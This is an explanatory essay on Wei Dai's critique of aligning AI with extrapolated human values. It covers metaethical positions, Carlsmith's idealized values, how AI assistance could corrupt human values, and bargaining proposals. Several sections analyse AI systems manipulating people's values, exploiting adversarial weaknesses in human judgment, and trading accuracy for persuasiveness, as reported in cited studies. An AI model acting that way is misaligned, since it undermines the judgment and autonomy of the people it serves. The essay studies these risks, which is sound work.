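# Wei Dai's doubts about aligning AI with extrapolated human values

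## What are extrapolated values, and what would have to be true for them to exist?

Extrapolated values are what a person, or humanity as a whole, would value after getting better information and reflecting for longer. Some writers on AI have proposed them as the goal for a very powerful AI, because the obvious alternative, an AI that carries out people's present wishes, would act on any mistakes in those wishes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. Moral mistakes can cause the same problem on a larger scale. Arbital's later page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes ancient Greeks who program a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle.

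Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that an AI should work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up farther together and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agree.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and AI safety, has questioned this kind of plan since 2010. Some of Dai's doubts are about whether reflection would corrupt people's values, or whether most people would reflect at all. A more basic doubt is whether extrapolated values exist. They give an AI a usable target only if reflection leads a given person to some definite answer, and CEV also requires different people's answers to overlap. Whether either condition holds is a question for metaethics, the study of what values and morality are rather than which acts are right.

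### Six accounts of what values are

*Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (Dai, 2014) lists six positions without choosing between them. The post aims to explain why Dai was uncertain about metaethics when many people seemed fairly certain of theirs. It covers what one should value, but not morality in the sense of cooperation and compromise. It also mostly ignores the academic debate over what moral words mean, because Dai could not see what that debate implied for these questions. The post does not work out what each position would mean for extrapolated values, but most of this follows from its descriptions of them.

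Position 1 holds that there are facts about what preferences one should have, just as there may be facts about which decision theory (rule for choosing between actions) one should use. On this view, species that manage to build intergalactic civilizations tend to discover these facts, so most intelligent beings end up with similar preferences. AIs that care only about making paperclips occasionally arise, but they remain a minor presence or lose out to more sophisticated minds. Dai labels this position "realist + internalist". Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, and internalism adds, roughly, that anyone who grasps such a fact is motivated by it. If Position 1 is true, a person's extrapolated values would be well defined and nearly everyone would share them, provided that human reflection is good enough to discover the facts.

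In position 2, "realist + externalist", moral facts still exist, and most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can discover them and find them motivating, but that part does not fully control what they do. When such beings settle on consistent values, those values are a compromise between the parts of the mind, so the beings share moral values but also have idiosyncratic ones. Extrapolated values would be well defined as long as the compromise has a definite outcome, and people would share the moral portion. But an AI aimed at them would pursue the whole compromise, including the values that came from less moral parts of the mind.

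On position 3, "relativist", no facts settle what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn things that are not yet preferences, such as emotions, drives, vague moral intuitions and circular likings, into preferences. These facts might cover what to do when someone learns that their values refer to things that don't exist. Dai argues for such facts on the grounds that it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. Each person's extrapolated values would be well defined, because there is a right way to derive them. Whether people's extrapolated values match would depend on how similar their emotions, drives, intuitions and likings are to begin with.

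Under position 4, "subjectivist", there are no translation facts either. People can only think about what preferences to hold until they make up their minds, in a way that depends on their own psychology. For each individual, this process converges on reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgments fit together and further reflection changes neither. The person can reasonably call the result their real values. One reader could not see how this differed from position 3. The answer in the comments was that under position 3 there are wrong ways to reflect, so someone could reach a stable equilibrium and still be wrong about their own values, whereas position 4 has no standard outside the equilibrium to judge it by. Extrapolated values remain well defined under position 4, but nothing makes different people's values converge, so another reader doubted that the position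 was compatible with CEV.

Under position 5, "moral anti-realist", even one person's reflection does not converge. Where it ends up depends on accidents, such as whether the person drank a cup of coffee before starting or the order in which they met the philosophical arguments. There are still facts about rationality, so an agent that is already rational has real values. But humans would have to become rational through reflection, so no person has a single set of extrapolated values, and humans cannot all share one.

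Position 6, "normative anti-realist", denies that there are any normative facts, including facts about what is rational. Dai's example is that no decision theory does better than every other in every situation, and that no obvious or widely accepted method determines which one is best overall. One commenter thought the first claim was nearly trivial, since for any decision theory one can imagine a world in which a powerful being destroys whoever uses it. The example therefore depends on the second claim. If there is no such method, then "better" reflection, a term in the definition of extrapolated values, has no agreed meaning.

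| Position | Dai's label | Well defined for one person? | Shared between people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts about what to value, which most minds discover | Realist + internalist | Yes | Yes, almost entirely |
| 2. Such facts exist but only partly govern minds | Realist + externalist | Yes, if the inner compromise is definite | The moral part |
| 3. Facts only about how to form preferences | Relativist | Yes | Only if people start out alike |
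| 4. No such facts, but each person's reflection converges | Subjectivist | Yes | Only if people's psychologies lead the same way |
| 5. Reflection diverges | Moral anti-realist | No | No single set to share |
| 6. No normative facts at all | Normative anti-realist | No, and "better reflection" is undefined too | No single set to share |

### How the order of arguments could matter

Position 5 can be true even if people are not wildly erratic, as a toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

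Suppose someone is undecided about a moral claim. We can measure their leaning in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is their credence in the claim, so a credence of 50% is zero. Argument A moves them by +1 and argument B by −1, but whichever they hear second has half the effect, perhaps because the first has already shaped how they see the issue.

- A first, then B: 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, a credence of 62%.
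- B first, then A: −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, a credence of 38%.

The same person hears the same two arguments but ends up leaning towards the claim in one case and against it in the other. More reflection may not fix this. If each new argument counts half as much as the one before it, and after A the person hears only opposing arguments as strong as B, their confidence in the claim will drift back towards 50% but never cross it, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1.

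Under position 5, the arguments are not evidence about any moral fact, so nothing determines how much weight A and B should carry, or makes it correct to weight them equally. Treating the discount as a bias and extrapolating the person without it would weight them equally, and both orders would end at zero. That correction would be right if A and B were two independent pieces of evidence about a matter of fact.

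Yudkowsky foresaw this kind of trouble. He called unpredictability in a person's extrapolated wishes "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle", and he wanted an AI that met too much of either to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. An AI that simulated both orders would find 62% in one run and 38% in the other, and would learn that it had no mandate on that claim. So divergence need not make CEV dangerous, but it limits what CEV can accomplish, more so the deeper it goes. Arbital treats agreement on the basics as the expected result: people may never agree on pizza toppings, but they do not want a paperclip-making AI to kill them, and a method of extrapolation that failed to find that much agreement would be suspect. That is a fair argument about survival, but it is much less reassuring about which minds matter or what the far future should contain,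 questions on which people meet the arguments late, if ever, and in no particular order.

### Yudkowsky's reply, and a complaint about the list

Dai also tried to place Yudkowsky among the six positions, which takes some care because Yudkowsky talks like a realist. In Dai's summary, Yudkowsky holds that there are moral facts about what values every intelligence should have, but that only humans are likely to discover these facts and be moved by them. Dai found this use of "moral facts" counterintuitive and reserved the term for facts that most intelligent beings could discover. He guessed that position 3 or maybe 4 was closest to Yudkowsky's view.

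Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* that, in Dai's terms, the answer is indeed "3-4". He thought enough was already known to reject internalism out of hand. In his view, the idea of a fact that would motivate every possible mind is a confusion. Humans feel motivated by the facts and mistake that feeling for a property of the facts. He would also replace much of what Dai calls "facts" with "validities", and ground these in values wherever they involve preference or choice, since nothing in the laws of physics makes one thing preferable to another.

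Under position 3, there is a right way to turn a tangle of drives into preferences. This claim is most useful if the right way doesn't depend on what the person already values. If it does depend on values, one has to ask whose, and position 3 starts to turn into position 4. Dai hedged between the two positions for a similar reason, because it was not clear whether Yudkowsky thought there were facts about forming preferences that are relevant to everyone, not just to humans.

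Another commenter objected to the whole exercise, arguing that nobody knows enough to reason about intergalactic civilizations, so the post privileges six loosely worded hypotheses out of countless others. The commenter thought it would be better to study something testable, such as whether the chess computer Deep Blue has values or merely preferences, and how the two differ. A reader with professional training in the subject replied that the six hypotheses cover a lot of the logical space and asked for two more. One suggestion in response was that no facts about value bind all intelligent beings, but that humans, once consistent, mostly share similar preferences and there are facts about what humans should value. Dai answered that this was only a subdivision of position 4 or 5.

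Dai's answer is logically sound, but that subdivision is the one that matters for judging CEV, because CEV needs humans to agree with one another, not with aliens. The list sorts views by what they imply for all intelligent beings, so positions 3 and 4 both leave open whether humans would agree. The list also treats convergence as all or nothing. One reader, who put their own view at "roughly a 4.3", probably had a more realistic picture, in which reflection may settle some of a person's questions and leave others to chance. The six positions are coarse, but the charge that they are arbitrary mostly fails.

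### Carlsmith's route to a related doubt

Dai reached the doubt by surveying several positions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) reached it in *On the limits of idealized values* by examining a single view, which he had long treated as his best guess and which is close to Dai's position 4. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if and because that person would have a favourable attitude towards it after some idealization procedure, such as acquiring full information or reflecting for a very long time. (Carlsmith calls extrapolated values "idealized values".) He asks which procedure this should be.

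If programmers give a robot the explicit goal "maximize paperclips", they can make the robot smarter and check that the goal hasn't changed. Humans have a jumble of beliefs, habits and desires instead of an explicit goal, and the extrapolation procedure is supposed to turn that jumble into values. Nobody can check whether the procedure has preserved a person's values, because on this view those values are whatever the procedure produces.

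Carlsmith illustrates the problem with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate machines that compute something ordinary Joe has no concept of. He describes it as "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe calls that a terrible mistake. The question is whether galaxy Joe is right, relative to ordinary Joe, or has become an alien.

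Carlsmith tries three ways of picking out the correct procedure. The first is to find one that is privileged regardless of the person's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, but the order in which someone learns things may change where they end up, much as in the toy calculation, and information alone does not resolve a conflict between two things they want for their own sake. Reflective equilibrium is also incomplete, because someone must still decide how much a simple principle counts against a strong intuition. The second way is to let the person's actual attitudes determine the procedure. But people have conflicting attitudes about how to reflect, just as they do about what to value, and this option also makes their present opinions about reflection infallible. The third way is to let their idealized attitudes determine the procedure, which is circular, like choosing a voting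 system by a vote held under the best voting system. Endorsement by idealized attitudes also proves too little, since a person brainwashed into loving paperclips might well endorse the brainwashing.

Academic philosophers have debated the same issue. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to David Sobel, David Enoch notes that theories that base moral facts on people's responses rarely count all actual responses. They privilege some, and that choice needs a justification.

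Carlsmith still thinks some choices would be mistakes. Many reflection procedures may converge, and even if they don't, none of his remotely plausible idealized selves wants to spend everything on eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing that would be a mistake by any of their standards. But he gives up the hope that extrapolated values could be a single standard waiting to be discovered, as moral facts are for a realist. He goes further than Dai here. If reflection converges, Dai's position 4 allows a person to call the result their real values, but Carlsmith thinks the person could still reject it. Someone who learned that their idealized self would be a monster need not defer to it, and the decision whether to defer partly determines what their values are. His argument does not affect positions 1 to 3, because each supplies the independent standard whose absence causes the problem. It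 does make position 4 harder to defend than Dai's list suggests, since the process of reflection that converges may be one of many.

### What the uncertainty means for a designer

Carlsmith once argued, roughly, that someone building an AI doesn't need to settle any of this. If realism is true and reflection finds the moral facts, extrapolated values will match them. If realism is true and reflection may miss the facts, reflecting is still the best anyone can do. If values simply are what reflection yields, then reflection gets them right by definition. He has since lost much of his confidence in the argument because it assumes that "do your reflection procedure" already refers to something definite.

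Dai argues that AI designs rest on metaethical assumptions whether or not the designers notice, and that a wrong assumption could be disastrous. Dai gave two examples in the discussion under *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, a November 2025 post. If moral realism is true, aligning an AI with human values is pointless, and the AI should instead find and follow the moral truth; but an AI built to do that would be a disaster if realism is false. The second example is noncognitivism, the view that moral claims are neither true nor false. Dai takes it to imply that people cannot be wrong about their values, so an AI has no reason to help them think. If people can be wrong, an AI built on noncognitivism would leave them with their errors. Dai suspects that many alignment researchers have made this second assumption unintentionally, by ignoring how people should reason about values. In the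 first example, "pointless" is too strong for a design like CEV under position 1, because CEV would arrive at the moral facts anyway. The word fits position 2 better, where extrapolated values can differ from the moral facts.

The post opens with a story about overconfidence. When Dai was an intern in the cryptography research department of a large software company, the boss asked Dai to break a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output should be impossible to predict. Its inventor, who worked elsewhere in the company, had rejected the standard advice to use an established algorithm. Dai had no experience in that kind of codebreaking but quickly found an attack that clearly worked, and the inventor gave up. This happens so often in cryptography that "don't roll your own crypto" has become part of the field's culture. Dai wants a similar norm for philosophy, under which people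 would keep inventing metaethical theories but would not build highly consequential systems that depend on them. Philosophical theories, however, can rarely be refuted so decisively. A critic can usually show only that a theory has an odd implication, and a determined defender can accept the implication.

A commenter objected that the analogy between cryptography and philosophy fails. Cryptographers can tell amateurs to use a trusted library because trusted libraries exist, whereas every well-studied metaethical theory has known problems. The post had already conceded that philosophy has no such library. Dai answered that the two fields are alike in how prone people are to overconfidence. The signs in philosophy are that different people confidently hold contradictory positions, that people accept very counterintuitive conclusions instead of becoming less sure, and that humans have explored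 only a tiny part of the space of possible arguments.

That defends the diagnosis, but the objection still applies to the advice. A designer who heeds the warning in metaethics has no alternative to install, whereas cryptography offers one. Dai suggests that designers instead look for schemes that do not depend on contested philosophy, or explain why the outcome would be at least acceptable under every position people now find plausible. Dai also suggests trying to solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed or fail. If these approaches look too hard, Dai thinks researchers should tell company leaders and governments so, and support a pause in AI development.

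CEV is not clearly acceptable under every position. It does well under position 1, and reasonably well under position 3 if humans start out alike. Under position 5 it relies on its instruction to stop when people's wishes diverge, and under position 6 even the instruction to extrapolate "better" reasoning lacks a settled meaning. If a superintelligent AI does what its user wants, the user could simply tell it to maximize ethical goodness, but the user, rather than the AI, would then have to make the contested choice of metaethics. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent-aligned AI* considers this case, but assumes a user who already endorses a common-sense democratic metaethics, such as CEV. Dai sees little sign that AI companies are equipped to make that choice, and says their alignment teams work with virtually no professional philosophical oversight.

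## Could reflection corrupt people's values, even with an aligned AI helping?

Suppose extrapolated values exist, so that good enough reflection would lead a person to a definite answer. The person's judgment may still fail while they reflect. Dai argued in two short posts from 2018, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, that this could happen even with the help of an aligned AI, one that tries to do what the person wants.

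### Human safety problems

The argument starts from two known flaws in AI systems. First, a system that learned to judge one kind of situation may judge another kind badly. Researchers call this change in situations distributional shift. An image classifier trained on daytime photographs, for example, might misread the same street at night. Second, people can search for inputs that a system gets wrong, which are called adversarial examples. A few imperceptible changes to a photograph can make the classifier confidently label it as something else.

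Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of such flaws, since the brain is also partly a learning system and was not designed with much foresight. Dai calls these flaws in humans "human safety problems". On this view, AI designers should not assume that humans are safe and ask only whether the AI will stay safe as it grows more powerful. AI might also help with these problems by strengthening the checks people already have, such as moral reflection, or by taking over some power from humans who are probably unsafe.

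One commenter argued that Dai had the danger backwards, because reflection goes astray and instinct is the safeguard. A grand theory of society may call for killing a whole class of people, for example, and people instinctively object. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but replied that instincts come from a narrow range of experience. If a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient, may the player shut it down? Does it matter whether the player saves the game first but never means to resume it, or whether identical creatures live on in other copies elsewhere in the galaxy? Leaving the game running isn't necessarily safe, because it may waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. Dai ended up treating instinct and reasoning as checks on each other, which seems right, though people have little basis for either in a case like this.

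### How a helpful AI could corrupt values by accident

Dai describes four ways in which an AI could corrupt people's values without meaning to.

- It could give people power, or put them in new situations, faster than their moral development can keep up.
- It could offer options that some part of their motivation cannot resist, like stronger forms of video game or social media addiction.
- While trying to find out what people most want or like, it could in effect search for adversarial examples to their values.
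- It could produce moral or philosophical arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong, perhaps because people asked for them.

Dai concedes that some of this would happen without AI, because people invent new addictions anyway. He worries that AI will speed up such inventions more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle them. *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* supports this with an analogy to the "polynomial hierarchy" in computer science, which ranks problems by difficulty. Proposed solutions to problems near the bottom are quick to check. Several approaches to alignment may mainly accelerate intellectual progress on problems of this kind, while philosophical problems may belong higher up, or nobody may know how to pose them as low-level problems. The analogy explains how an AI could be helpful in general and still leave people less prepared for what it makes possible, though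 it doesn't prove that philosophy would fall behind.

A commenter asked why an aligned AI would let any of this happen, since it would share its user's wish not to be corrupted and, if it were much smarter than Dai, would surely notice the problem too. Dai answered that many users may not care about the problem, and that under some alignment schemes their AIs would care no more than they do. Even if the user does care, the AI will face choices it cannot settle by itself, and it may not know how to ask the user about them without influencing the answer. If it is very cautious, it may fail to act or keep choosing poor options that merely seem safe. If it is less cautious, it may corrupt the user while trying hard not to. This reply is more troubling than the list of routes because it applies even when the AI is careful and intelligent.

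### What a search does to unreliable judgments

This example of the search route uses invented numbers. An AI looks for the future a person would rate highest. It considers 1,000 familiar futures and 1,000 strange ones, all truly worth 0 to the person. The person's ratings contain random errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar futures and 10 for strange ones.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. So the person will rate the best-looking familiar future at about 3.2 and the best-looking strange one at about 32. The AI will almost always choose a strange future, expecting it to be worth about 32, but the person will get one worth 0.

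The search usually picks a strange future even though the person's ratings of strange futures are correct on average. This is because it picks the largest error, and the largest errors occur where distributional shift has made the person's judgment least reliable. Even with only ten strange futures against the 1,000 familiar ones, it picks a strange one about 99% of the time.

Nothing is lost when every future is worth 0. But suppose the 1,000 familiar futures are each actually worth 10. The best-looking one will be rated about 13, the AI will still prefer the strange future rated 32, and the person will end up with a future worth 0 instead of one worth 10.

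An AI that knew how unreliable the ratings were could correct for this. If it expected true values to vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the usual statistical correction would be to multiply each familiar rating by 1/(1 + 1) and each strange rating by 1/(1 + 100). In the original example, the familiar future's 3.2 would become 1.6 and the strange future's 32 would become about 0.3, so the AI would choose the familiar one. The danger therefore comes from searching without knowing where human judgment is poor, and Dai asks how anyone would find that out.

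### If a person's values are the standard, how can they be wrong?

The example assumes that a future has a true worth apart from the person's rating of it. In the sharpest objection in the comments on *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, a commenter denied that such a worth exists. A classifier that mislabels a photograph is wrong about what the photograph shows, but a person's values are supposed to be the standard the AI aligns to, so it is unclear what they could be wrong about. On this view, if they could be wrong about objective morality, designers should align the AI to that instead. The commenter accepted that values can be inconsistent or change, but regarded those as separate problems.

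Dai had no formal answer, but answered informally that a person's values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations and behave randomly outside it. It would be a mistake to treat the random part as what the person really values and maximize it.

The search example supports part of this answer without appealing to objective morality. Suppose the person rates the winning future again a year later, and the error is different. The second rating will be 0 on average, not 32. We can call the 32 a fluke because the person's own later rating disagrees with it. An AI following CEV might catch this case too, because the unstable ratings would show up as the "spread" that Yudkowsky wanted it to look for.

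Asking again does not help if the error is stable, since someone might rate the strange future at 32 every time. The objector pressed this point, arguing that anything a person values for its own sake is arbitrary, in the sense that no further reason supports it, so a strange preference between two alien situations cannot be wrong by that person's own standards. Dai replied that values about familiar situations that someone learned as a child, or values with a deep philosophical justification, still seem less arbitrary than a value someone holds because cosmic rays once hit their brain. Random extrapolations look more like the cosmic-ray case. Philosophical reasoning might then show whether there is a right way to extend the less arbitrary values to strange situations.

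Dai does not say how to tell where the sensible region ends, or why a value's familiarity should give it authority. Children also learn prejudices, and some moral views that people now take for granted would have seemed bizarre to their ancestors. It is also unclear whether there is a right way to extend values, since reflection might diverge, as it does under position 5 in Dai's list of metaethical views.

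The objector also doubted that people's values become random in alien situations, and expected to feel indifferent instead. Dai partly agreed. People apply their values to mental models of the world rather than directly to physical reality, so they may be unable to model a very alien situation, and so unable to judge it. But the process that builds these models could have adversarial examples of its own. Dai suggests that many ineffective charities work this way, by exploiting the part of the brain that estimates how much a person's actions help others. This kind of error is the hardest for the objector to dismiss, because the donor is wrong about a fact. It should also be the easiest for extrapolation to fix, since extrapolated values are defined partly by having better information.

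Another commenter argued that if people can never recognize the situations in which their values go wrong, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, they are immune, as an AI that modelled them accurately would be. This leaves out timing, since people often recognize an addiction as a mistake only after years of it, or see it clearly in somebody else.

### Can careful reasoning catch the errors?

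Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the analogy between humans and AI systems was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's intuitive value judgments to be badly wrong outside their present environment. But he thought people should often be able to notice that a case is strange, because they can also reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge.

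Dai thought it plausible that explicit reasoning would reach correct judgments given enough time and friendly people to talk to. But it can be wrong very often before then, and perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever reach them. Intuition and reasoning check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. The check fails when both err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or when one is so confident that it overrides the other. Dai offered Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases in which humans had already defeated this check, and doubted that it would withstand anything that optimizes harder than humans do.

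Shah agreed on balance that persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist. But explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved, whereas adversarial examples fool AI systems with inputs very similar to their training data. This is good evidence that human judgment doesn't fail as soon as the surroundings change. It is weaker evidence that people can resist arguments selected for their power to persuade, because people may cope well with unfamiliar environments and still be misled by a capable opponent.

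### Deliberate manipulation

The second problem in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* involves an opponent. Dai expects a world with many AIs, some unaligned and others aligned to different owners. Each owner has an incentive to use AI to shift other people's values in the owner's favor, even if those people lose more than the owner gains.

Dai thinks attackers have the advantage because their success is easy to measure. An AI can check whether the target has accepted the new values or started to act in the attacker's interest, and learn from the result. Defenders have no such test, because nobody knows how to distinguish manipulation from useful information or honest discussion. A person could cut off all contact, including with humans who might be repeating an AI's message, but would then lose most of what moral development depends on.

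People with simple values also have an advantage over people whose values are complex and uncertain. Someone who is sure that the only goal is to glorify their god, or to make technology as advanced as possible, can tell an AI to block every message that might change their mind. Dai cannot do this, because someone who expects to need further moral development has to stay open to argument. Dai acknowledged that both sides could be tempted to manipulate each other, and might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to do the same.

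Experiments on persuasion support the point about measurement. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. They then compared the participants' opinions with those of a control group. The researchers also trained a model to predict changes in belief and used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open-source models, this added 2.3 percentage points to the average shift in opinion but cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In one part of the study, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four further experiments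 totalling 18,978 conversations. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching, which suggests that its advantage came from the quantity of information it provided rather than from irresistible arguments.

Two other studies from 2026 examine values more directly than the studies of political opinions do. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. When a chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it stood at 4.7 two weeks later. The sample is small. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme first answers tend to drift anyway, but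 the researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated analysis to study 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's value judgments, typically because the user systematically handed moral judgment over to the AI. The researchers detected no case in which the distortion had actually happened, but a single transcript would rarely reveal one. In separate feedback data, users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, values or actions more often than of conversations in general, which fits Dai's worry about options that people find hard to resist. The four studies show that AI can shift judgments in minutes, but none tests whether people who went on thinking for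 years would correct the shift or build on it.

Shah questioned the focus on values, arguing that competing superintelligent AIs could do many bad things even if each were aligned to someone, much as nuclear-armed states can. Shah preferred to avoid that situation altogether. Dai answered that AIs might solve this general problem by becoming very good at cooperating, perhaps by merging in a way that each could verify. But he said the terms would probably reflect how much power each side had beforehand, so people with complex and uncertain values would still do badly if manipulation had already weakened their position.

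### Can the problem wait?

Paul Christiano, a leading advocate of intent alignment (making an AI try to do what its user wants), agreed that people behave badly on some inputs and that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values. But he questioned how urgent and tractable this problem is compared with intent alignment, which he thought he was better placed to work on. He also thought the available solutions look quite different from those for security flaws in AI systems.

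The analogy with AI made Dai think the problem was larger. Dai had previously thought of human failings as something like software bugs that appear in rare cases, but now suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small, poorly defined range of situations and badly outside it. If that is right, an intent-aligned AI could quickly take people out of that range just by giving them what they ask for.

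Christiano expected AI systems to do most of the thinking about deliberation eventually, but he didn't want to wait too long because people could suffer a lot of damage before then. He suggested studying which pressures corrupt values, building AIs that are better at helping people clarify what they want, and choosing safer default settings for technologies that might manipulate people. Shah was more willing to leave the problem to the future, and Dai asked that researchers who do so at least acknowledge that somebody will have to solve it. Dai was still trying to communicate the problem in 2025, when *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of issues to make clearer to researchers, company leaders and policymakers, gave human-AI safety its own heading.

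*Three AI Safety Related Ideas* also proposes a safeguard in which an AI's final goal would be whatever a group of idealized humans would value in reflective equilibrium. These humans would be detailed brain emulations living together in a familiar, supportive virtual environment where no outside AI could manipulate them. Running the emulations would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from actual people. If those people later became corrupted, a more powerful AI could instead work out the idealized humans' values directly.

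Shah at first preferred to trust real people facing a situation over sheltered people reasoning about it from afar. Christiano replied that idealized humans could choose to have whatever experiences they thought would improve their judgment, and Shah accepted the point. The emulations might still conclude that they are living in a simulation and act differently, or favour their own interests over those of the people they stand in for. Sheltering them from outside manipulators also wouldn't protect them from bad arguments they invent themselves. Dai acknowledges that even idealized humans may not be perfectly safe.

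## Do most people want to reflect on their morality, and would their values converge?

Protecting people's reflection from corruption does little for those who don't want to reflect. In his 2021 post *Morality is Scary*, Dai worries that many AI alignment researchers have a view of human morality that fits only a small fraction of humans, notably moral philosophers and the researchers themselves. On this view, people suspect they are confused about morality and are willing to reason their way out.

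Dai's example is Joe Carlsmith, who sometimes imagines a "ghost" version of himself that leaves his body with his present concerns and beliefs. The ghost can travel anywhere in space and time, change one thing in the world, watch what follows and rewind, all without harming anyone. It sees Carlsmith from outside, as one creature among a great many. Carlsmith doesn't treat the ghost's opinion as final, but if it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

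Dai thinks *The Status Game*, a book by the journalist Will Storr, describes most people better. Storr argues that people display virtue to win standing in their group, and that this is useful because the reward of status gets them to put others first. Humans evolved with only a few vague rules, such as to appear virtuous and to favour their own group, and cultures make up the rest. In Madagascar it is taboo to eat a blind hen, and Marie Stopes, a celebrated campaigner for birth control, held eugenic views that would destroy her reputation today. Such rules feel like facts to the people who hold them. The writer Arthur Koestler recalled that when he joined the Communist Party in 1931 the whole universe seemed to fall into place, and that afterwards a convert fears only losing the faith.

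Some of Storr's evidence is weak. He cites a study in which only 31 of 11,672 American organ donations were anonymous, but living donors usually give to relatives or friends, who would know who the donor was anyway. The variety of moral codes and the certainty of converts better support Dai's point that many people are not looking for mistakes in their morality.

### Asking an AI for fewer doubts

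Such a person might ask an aligned AI to make them more moral, and might partly mean that they want fewer doubts about what they already believe. If the AI did as asked, it would help end their reflection, even though nobody had manipulated them and the AI had understood the request.

CEV partly avoids this problem because it is based on what people would wish if they knew more, even if they would never choose to learn more. But it is also based on what they would wish if they were more like the people they wish they were, and a believer may wish to believe more firmly. The result depends on how the AI balances these two instructions.

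Dai also asked whether the ghost inherits Carlsmith's desire for status. Carlsmith answered that it starts out wanting status as much as he does, but cannot get the normal kind because it is outside society. He added that looking at the world as a whole tends to make the ghost care less about him in particular. Dai saw no reason to idealize oneself in this way unless some normative fact required it. If Storr is right, the choice could matter a lot, because without an audience a person's moral beliefs may lose much of their purpose.

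In a later comment, Dai added that people rarely discuss this side of morality because talking about status is bad for one's status. Few people want to admit that they hold a moral view to win a status contest. Dai suspects that no technical or philosophical advance would fix this.

*Morality is Scary* ends with the admission that part of Dai is more scared of many futures in which "alignment is solved" than of one in which a paperclip-making AI wipes out biological life. Extinction would end suffering, whereas people with powerful AIs and unexamined moral certainties could create suffering on an astronomical scale. In the comments, Dai clarified that this fear came from the selfish part and the part that leans towards negative utilitarianism, which prioritizes reducing suffering. The ordinary utilitarian part worried only about waste, and Dai conceded that a utilitarian would probably prefer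 almost any aligned future to paperclips.

### Kosoy's private utopias

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Dai's division of people into two types. She argued that nearly everyone's morality rests on something like a status game, and that philosophers belong to a tribe that awards status differently. Dai agreed and saw this as another reason to worry, because AI might also disrupt the philosophers' game once everyone uses AI advisers to play it.

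Kosoy was more optimistic because she thought status games hardly affect people's real values. She thought these values are largely genetic and fixed, and include some concern for other people's happiness, though much more for some people than for others. Status games determine which values people pretend to have. Dai asked how anyone would find the real ones. Kosoy proposed looking for the values that make a person's behaviour seem most like that of a rational agent. Dai had not come across this theory before and asked for a fuller account, but Kosoy had not written one. Dai also pointed out that concern for others does not stop people from committing atrocities in the name of morality if it is weak enough compared with their other values, and Kosoy agreed.

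Kosoy's main proposal does not require people to agree. The AI would bargain on everyone's behalf, and at a minimum it could build each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person liked. Dai doubted that isolation would suit people who spend so much of their lives competing for status, and suggested they might fill their utopias with low-status people to lord over or simulations of their enemies to punish. Kosoy replied that the AI would forbid simulating anyone already alive without their consent. Dai asked why bargaining would produce that rule if a large bloc wanted to punish someone and only the victim and a few others objected.

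The answer depends on the method of bargaining. Kosoy takes everyone's death as the fallback if no agreement is reached. Nash bargaining, a standard method, picks the outcome for which the product of everyone's gains over the fallback is largest. As an invented example, suppose the only choice is whether to torment one hated person, and that doing so cuts the victim's gain from 10 to 1 and raises each enemy's gain from 10 to 11. The victim's loss divides the product by 10, and each enemy's gain multiplies it by 1.1. Since 1.1 to the power of 25 is about 10.8, Nash bargaining chooses the torment if there are at least 25 enemies.

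Kosoy saw this weakness and preferred the Kalai–Smorodinsky method, which measures each person's gain as a share of their best possible gain and makes the smallest share as large as possible. In the example, torment would leave the victim with a tenth of their best possible gain, while mercy leaves each enemy with ten elevenths, so the victim is spared. She later suggested bargaining in two rounds. In the first, the AI treats each person as if everyone else's experiences were already as that person would like, which removes any gain from interfering in other lives. The result becomes the fallback for a second round, in which all preferences count.

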